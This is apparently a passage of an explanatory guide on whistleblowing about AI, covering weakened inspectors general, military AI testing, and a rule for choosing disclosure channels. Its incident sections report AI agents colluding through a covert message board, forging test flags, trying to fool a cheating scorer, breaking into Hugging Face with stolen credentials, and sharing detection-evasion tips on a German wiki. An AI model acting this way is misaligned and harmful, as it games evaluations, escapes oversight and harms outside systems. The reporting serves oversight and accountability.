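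Her office asked for the directions at least once a month. In February 2026 her successor, Christopher Fox, a former aide to Gabbard, hand-delivered the complaint to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the intelligence committees. Three weeks later the employee still had no directions, and officials had withheld the underlying report on grounds of executive privilege, according to *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office.

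Gabbard's office said everything she did was lawful, and Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, called the complaint "not credible". Fox blamed the delay on the complaint's extreme secrecy, a government shutdown and the change of inspector general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. He also said nobody had told Gabbard about the request for directions. Even if these explanations are true and the allegation is unfounded, the law set no deadline for giving directions, so the employee's right to speak to Congress depended on the office of the person they had accused.

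According to The Republic, Fox said he would not have treated the complaint as an urgent concern, in which case lawmakers would never have received it. Congress gave inspectors general sole authority to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern in 2022, after a dispute over a 2019 complaint that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general at the time, found the allegation credible, but the acting director consulted the White House and the Justice Department and did not forward the complaint within seven days. Congress received it only after the White House had released a record of the call between the two presidents, and it led to Trump's first impeachment.

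Making the inspector general's decision final helps a whistleblower only if the inspector general is independent. Trump dismissed Atkinson in 2020. In April 2026 Gabbard's office, ODNI, asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting one or more former intelligence employees over their part in the impeachment, according to the Washington Examiner's *ODNI files criminal referrals for ex-inspector general and whistleblower* (2026). ODNI (2026) argued that Atkinson had relied on second-hand evidence from biased witnesses. That is a fair criticism of an investigation, but the White House's own record confirmed that Trump had asked for Biden to be investigated. An employee who uses the official route now has to consider that a later administration may treat doing so as a crime.

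### The dismissals of inspectors general

In January 2025, during his first week back in office, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including Storch, who had moved from the NSA to the Pentagon. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and Trump gave neither. Eight of those dismissed sued. In September, a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law, but did not reinstate them because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

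Newhouse (2026) reported in *Who watches the watchdogs?* that by June 2026 Trump had dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general and his administration had withheld money from the council that coordinates them. Some inspector general offices still criticise their own agencies, as the NSA's did over nondisclosure agreements. But an inspector general considering a complaint about a senior official now knows that there may be no remedy for an illegal dismissal.

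The Pentagon's procedures have changed too. In a September 2025 memo, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every complaint be assessed for credibility within seven days and dismissed if it fails, according to MeriTalk. Quick screening can spare innocent people long investigations. But investigators would struggle to judge a technical complaint about an AI model in a week, and might reject it simply because they did not understand it.

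The old system was far from ideal. The War Horse, a news site covering the military, described the case of Shannon Bencs, a Navy officer who reported fuel leaks at Pearl Harbor before a major spill contaminated drinking water there. She lost her post in 2021. After almost four years, the Pentagon's inspector general issued preliminary findings that her commander had a motive to retaliate but that her bad evaluations were unrelated to her reports. An advocate for military whistleblowers quoted in the article cites congressional research in which investigators substantiated only 2.4% of reprisal complaints. Some of the unsubstantiated complaints were probably weak, as with the nuclear regulator's figures, but a rate that low gives an employee little reason to count on protection.

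Employees can also be pressured through their security clearances, since those who lose a clearance usually lose their job. Curlee argues in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that intelligence staff are learning to stay silent because of a campaign of dismissals and revoked clearances.

### Oversight of military AI

Abra Ganz, who wrote the guide to AI whistleblower laws with Koch, leads research on how the Pentagon oversees its use of AI. In April 2026 she spoke at Harvard with Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer who runs Psst.org, a nonprofit that supports tech whistleblowers. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement of the talk, *Who Watches the Warfighters?* (2026), describes their concern that the systems for catching failures and protecting those who report them are not keeping up with the military's adoption of AI.

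Good evidence supports the first half of that concern. An inspector general who receives a complaint about a targeting model needs someone who can test it. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) finds that nobody in the Pentagon can do this independently on the necessary scale. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025. The department relies on tests that vendors supply, while a January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to assign responsibility for AI oversight, but the Pentagon missed the deadlines for all three.

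Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2024 evaluation in which Maven, a system that helps the military choose targets, identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The military has since used Maven to help generate about 1,000 targets in the first day of a campaign against Iran. The system may have improved a great deal in two years, but no newer results are public. A company engineer who has seen the current error rate could therefore know something that neither Congress nor the Pentagon's testers can easily check.

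The engineer's company may not want to raise the problem. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* notes that industry leaders are taking a larger role in testing and overseeing technology they have a financial stake in. The Pentagon has orders to end contracts with companies that limit how it uses their models, a policy that grew out of its dispute with Anthropic. A lab that reported a weakness in its product could fear losing its contract.

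The defence contractor law protects reports to any member of Congress, so the engineer can bypass both organisations. The armed services committees are a sensible place to start, since they write the annual defence bill and have staff cleared to read classified test results. Before sending anything classified, the engineer should ask the committee how to deliver it, because a member's ordinary office may not be allowed to receive it.

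## Combining channels, with worked cases

An insider can use one of several intermediaries, such as a congressional committee, before or instead of going directly to the public, a regulator or a security agency. A committee can demand a targeting model's test results and question the people who could repair it, though the committee can't repair the model itself.

### Lawyers, advisers and legislators

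A lawyer is usually the safest person to call first. Courts rarely force lawyers to reveal what a client said when seeking legal advice. A lawyer can describe a case to an agency without naming the client and find out whether it would want the report. The Securities and Exchange Commission lets whistleblowers seeking an award stay anonymous until it pays them, but only if a lawyer represents them.

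Few lawyers can tell whether a test result is alarming, but an insider can ask an expert anonymously through Third Opinion. A general question, such as how often a monitoring system should be expected to miss a model copying its own files, reveals very little, but a question about a training method that only one lab uses would identify the employer. The expert also has to trust the insider's description of the facts.

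The nonprofit Psst.org lets workers deposit an account of a concern in an encrypted store, and its lawyers look for accounts that match. Two engineers who each thought they were alone can then come forward together, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss their story as one person's grudge.

Unlike a lawyer, a member of Congress can disclose an insider's information in official proceedings without being sued or prosecuted for it, because the US Constitution protects what members say there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record. The protection doesn't cover the source, so the insider still needs a whistleblower law. Most members can only make requests, which nobody is obliged to answer, although a committee can issue a subpoena. In October 2026, for example, twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman urging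 him to protect whistleblowers and keep a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Outside evaluators are the intermediaries best able to understand a technical concern, and events in the summer of 2026 tested how far an insider can rely on them.

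In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data proving it had got in. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an estimate that about 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into in the required way.

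OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software through the same internal system. One agent found that it could leave messages there by creating folders with long names. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI had built no such check. One agent directed much of the work and handed out hundreds of assignments.

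About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had already gone to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an internal alert pointed OpenAI to its own systems. OpenAI found the evidence on 20 July and admitted responsibility on 21 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives this chronology.

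OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is hard to reconcile with the later chronology, in which the alert came three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. In its full report in August, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. An employee who noticed such a signal in June would have had a near miss to report, but few American laws give anyone a reason to ask for near-miss reports.

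### The incidents that came later

In late August two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, searched the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents and found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German site for programmers. Agents had turned it into another message board, where they shared ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) gives evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. About half used names suggesting a link to the company, much of the traffic came from a cloud service it sometimes uses, and its employees later visited the site repeatedly.

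The activity had begun in May. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks and kept it quiet. Four people said that attempts to widen the company's investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false and said it could not respond to findings it had not been allowed to see.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, adds later reports involving an Australian Medicare site and the websites of US government agencies. All three campaign for whistleblowers or have left a lab, so they are hardly neutral, but the record on the first two incidents supports them. Outsiders made both public, and the insiders who knew about the German site spoke to a reporter only after somebody else had found it.

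### METR's inquiry

OpenAI invited the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to study what the agents had done. Two METR employees and one from Redwood were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but stayed for six because the company kept offering them more data. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in depth with nine researchers. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

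OpenAI decided which dates the inquiry covered. The inquiry left out earlier incidents during training and the days after 13 July, when agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also left out how OpenAI had investigated and what it planned to fix. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could describe the terms and say whether the removals mattered. METR noted few removals that mattered.

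The result was still useful. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had the flags and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, which is a more elaborate kind of deception. No reporter could have established that without the transcripts.

Two weaknesses in the inquiry matter to insiders. The first is that three people could not read all the material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although copies of the same model had joined the attack. They could not rule out that it misled them. The second is that outside evaluators need a company's permission to return, which gives them a reason to soften criticism. The three admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and say this affected some drafting choices but not their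 conclusions.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called its four commitments "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." One of the commitments was to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

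The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to set minimum standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. The published timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish and gives employees no right to speak to them. An insider would need that right before treating an auditor as a safe recipient.

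### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers became public on 1 October, two days after the accord. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team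 members*, 2026).

The three researchers give different accounts. Korbak says the company told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang's case involved no outsider. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove that access, but the department failed to do so. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

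In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny leaking information about a new model to the press. They ask OpenAI to honour its promise to embed outside auditors, and to write down how employees may work with them.

Outsiders can't settle who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing private or confidential material, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. But Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the inquiry during the inquiry itself, which would make "clear policies" an overstatement. The company has not publicly contradicted their claim.

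Talking to an outside evaluator can be risky even when the employer has arranged the contact, because California's and New York's whistleblower laws protect reports to officials and managers but don't name outside evaluators as protected recipients. An employee assigned to work with an evaluator should get written instructions about what they may share, and keep a copy where company policy allows. If the employee finds something the evaluator isn't allowed to see, an official is the safer person to tell.

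### What Anthropic redacted

METR had broader access at Anthropic that autumn. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

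The reason is plausible, because if AI is speeding up AI research, an account of exactly how would help every competitor do the same. That makes the account hazardous as well as commercially secret. Readers can't tell how much of what Anthropic removed was hazardous and how much was a commercial secret. The arrangement was still much better than silent editing, because METR secured the right to say that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

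In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR examined that section of the company's public August report, using a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The timing suggests that the review may have influenced this announcement, though Anthropic might have been about to make it anyway.

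In this case, Anthropic decided which parts of the report to restrict and did not have to show them to any public official. A regulator with the power to demand the unredacted version could check whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Until a regulator has that version, only METR, Anthropic and Anthropic's employees can check the conclusions against the evidence.

### Coordinated disclosure and compulsory investigations

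Software security already has a routine for sharing dangerous information in stages. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. When a flaw affects many companies, an organization such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all.

In 2024 Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a similar system for dangerous AI capabilities. A developer or researcher who discovered one would tell a government coordinator, who would alert the agencies and companies able to prepare a defence. The labs did part of this when they told the government about their progress on breaking encryption, but a coordinator would also have had to warn hospitals and banks.

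The disclosure routine for software flaws doesn't fully suit AI capabilities. A fix eventually makes most software flaws harmless, so the finder knows roughly when it will be safe to publish. But a lab can't remove a capability from copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and another lab may be about to develop the same capability independently. A coordinator would have to set the publication date by how long defenders need to prepare.

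The other proposal is to make investigations compulsory. When an American airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board can examine the wreckage and subpoena records without the airline's permission. Nobody can use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to obstruct the investigation. Since 1976, pilots and mechanics have also been able to report near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days.

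According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators of an AI incident need to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar cases. OpenAI provided some of this voluntarily. Under a compulsory system, investigators would also choose which dates to examine.

Such a system would also help insiders. If the law required companies to report every escape from a test environment, hiding one would be a violation, and even Californian employees outside risk roles could report it with legal protection. But investigators would collect a great deal of hazardous detail in one place, so they would need better security than most civilian agencies have had.

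### A rule for comparing two channels

Suppose an insider can tell either the public (channel 1) or a civilian regulator (channel 2). Let *a* be the chance that the disclosure leads to effective action, *B* the harm that action would avert, *l* the chance that hazardous detail reaches someone who will use it, and *H* the harm that person would do. The expected benefit of a channel is *aB* − *lH*. The public is the better choice when its benefit is larger, which rearranges to:

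**(a₁ − a₂)B > (l₁ − l₂)H**

The left side is the insider's gain from the public's greater chance of forcing action, and the right side is the harm from the extra risk of a leak. Only the ratio of *H* to *B* matters, so *B* can be 100 in every case. All the numbers below are invented to show how the rule works.

| | False safety claim | Flaw exposing model weights | Help with a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
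| Chance of action: public, regulator | 50%, 40% | 60%, 40% | 50%, 30% |
| Chance of a leak: public, regulator | 20%, 5% | 50%, 5% | 10%, 1% |
| Harm from a leak (*H*) | 5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| (a₁ − a₂)B | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| (l₁ − l₂)H | 0.75 | 45 | 90 |
| Better channel | Public | Regulator | Regulator |
| Answer flips if *H* | rises above 67 | falls below 44 | falls below 222 |

Consider a lab that tells customers its model passed a safety test it had failed. The evidence contains almost nothing hazardous, so the risk of a leak barely affects the choice, and *H* would have to be more than 13 times larger to change the answer. The regulator's competence matters far more, because the regulator would become the best choice if its chance of acting rose from 40% to 50%. A 50% chance is quite possible in California, where a materially false statement about catastrophic risk is illegal and an investigator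 only has to compare two documents.

For the flaw exposing model weights, by contrast, going public would do more harm than good because a news story would show thieves where to look. The insider can reduce that risk by saying publicly only that the company broke a security promise, without naming any system. The chance of a leak might then drop from 50% to 15%. That would lower the expected harm from going public to 10, less than the gain of 20, so going public would be the better choice. It would also be the better choice once the company had fixed the flaw.

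The weapons case is the hardest to judge. Publishing the warning but giving the prompts and answers only to the regulator might cut the leak risk of going public from 10% to 2%. The extra expected harm of going public, compared with telling only the regulator, would then fall from 90 to 10, and going public would be the better choice. But if a leak would do 3,000 in harm instead of 1,000, the extra expected harm would be 30, and telling only the regulator would be better again. Nobody can estimate such a harm to within a factor of three. An insider whose answer depends on that guess should ask a specialist to read the public version, and tell the regulator while waiting.

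The same rule can compare a regulator with a security agency. If the agency has a 50% chance of acting on the weapons report and a 2% chance of leaking it, against 30% and 1% for the regulator, telling the agency instead adds 20 units of expected benefit and 10 of expected harm, so the agency looks better. But the agency might also overreact, as it arguably did after Amazon's warning about Fable 5. A 10% chance of an overreaction that does 150 units of harm adds another 15 units of expected harm, which makes the regulator the better choice.

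### When the recipient is the suspect

If the concern is that a government is misusing AI, telling the agency responsible is worse than telling no one, because it gives that agency time to hide the evidence and look for the source.

Suppose a congressional committee has a 40% chance of stopping an unlawful surveillance programme if an insider goes to it first. If the insider complains to the agency running the programme instead, the agency has a 2% chance of stopping it, and the committee's chance falls to 20% because records have disappeared. Going to the agency and then the committee therefore has a 2% + (98% × 20%), or about 22%, chance of success, compared with 40% for going straight to the committee.

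The insider should therefore look for a recipient that the suspect can't command. If the suspect is an American agency, that could be a congressional committee, preferably one that hasn't already approved the programme, or an inspector general who still has some independence. A state attorney general doesn't answer to the president but usually can't see classified material. The EU's AI Office would rarely help, because the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The press is an option when the evidence is unclassified, such as a company's contract terms, but an insider who leaks classified evidence risks prison.

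Not everyone in a government is part of the misconduct. If a single office is breaking the rules, its department may want to know. An insider can judge whom to tell by checking whether a potential recipient approved the conduct or works for someone who did.

### Whom to tell first, and when to move on

Comparing channels one at a time understates what an insider can do, because an insider who reports confidentially can usually still go public later. In the earlier example of the false safety claim, going public at once has a 50% chance of success. Telling the regulator first has a 40% chance, and going public only if that fails raises the total to 40% + (60% × 50%), or 70%.

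That figure is too optimistic if the two chances are linked. A regulator may decline because the evidence is weak, in which case a reporter may decline too. The harm may also happen before the regulator answers. If the chance of that is more than about 29%, the 70% falls below 50% and the insider should go public immediately. The chance might be that high for a model due for release next week, but not for a missing safety report from last year.

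For most concerns, a sensible order is a lawyer, then the company if it can be trusted not to destroy evidence, then a regulator, and then the public. An insider who finds a security flaw should tell the company early, even if relations are bad, because only the company can fix it. Someone whose managers are the problem can skip them, though under New York's law an insider usually has to try to tell the employer first.

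It helps to decide in advance when to escalate, since people who have already taken one risk tend to keep waiting. Three months is a reasonable limit for a regulator, because European authorities must give feedback within that time. Several events should shorten it:

- The recipient replies that it has no power to act.
- The company brings forward the release.
- Records start to disappear.
- Part of the story leaks, so that silence no longer protects anything.

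A recipient who is visibly working on the problem deserves more time, perhaps the six months the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows itself for simpler concerns.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes the insider is right. If there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, the expected benefit of reporting it halves, but a leaked method may be just as harmful. False alarms also make recipients slower to believe the next person. Both are good reasons to consult a colleague or an anonymous expert before choosing a channel.

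It also treats each disclosure as a single event. Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report would make labs less willing to let investigators in. The OpenAI dismissals, whatever the reasons behind them, may have a similar effect on employees. Wang warned that staff would conclude that working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired. These effects are hard to quantify, but they may matter more than the case at hand.

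The formula's largest omission is the insider's own risk. Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose most of what his family owned, and other insiders could lose a visa or go to prison. It would be a mistake to add these losses in the same units as a catastrophe, because they would hardly change the answer, yet the insider has to live with them. An insider who knows they won't take a particular risk should set that channel's chance of action to zero and compare the ones that remain. For example, if they are too frightened to give a newspaper a front-page story, a protected report to a mediocre regulator is the better option.
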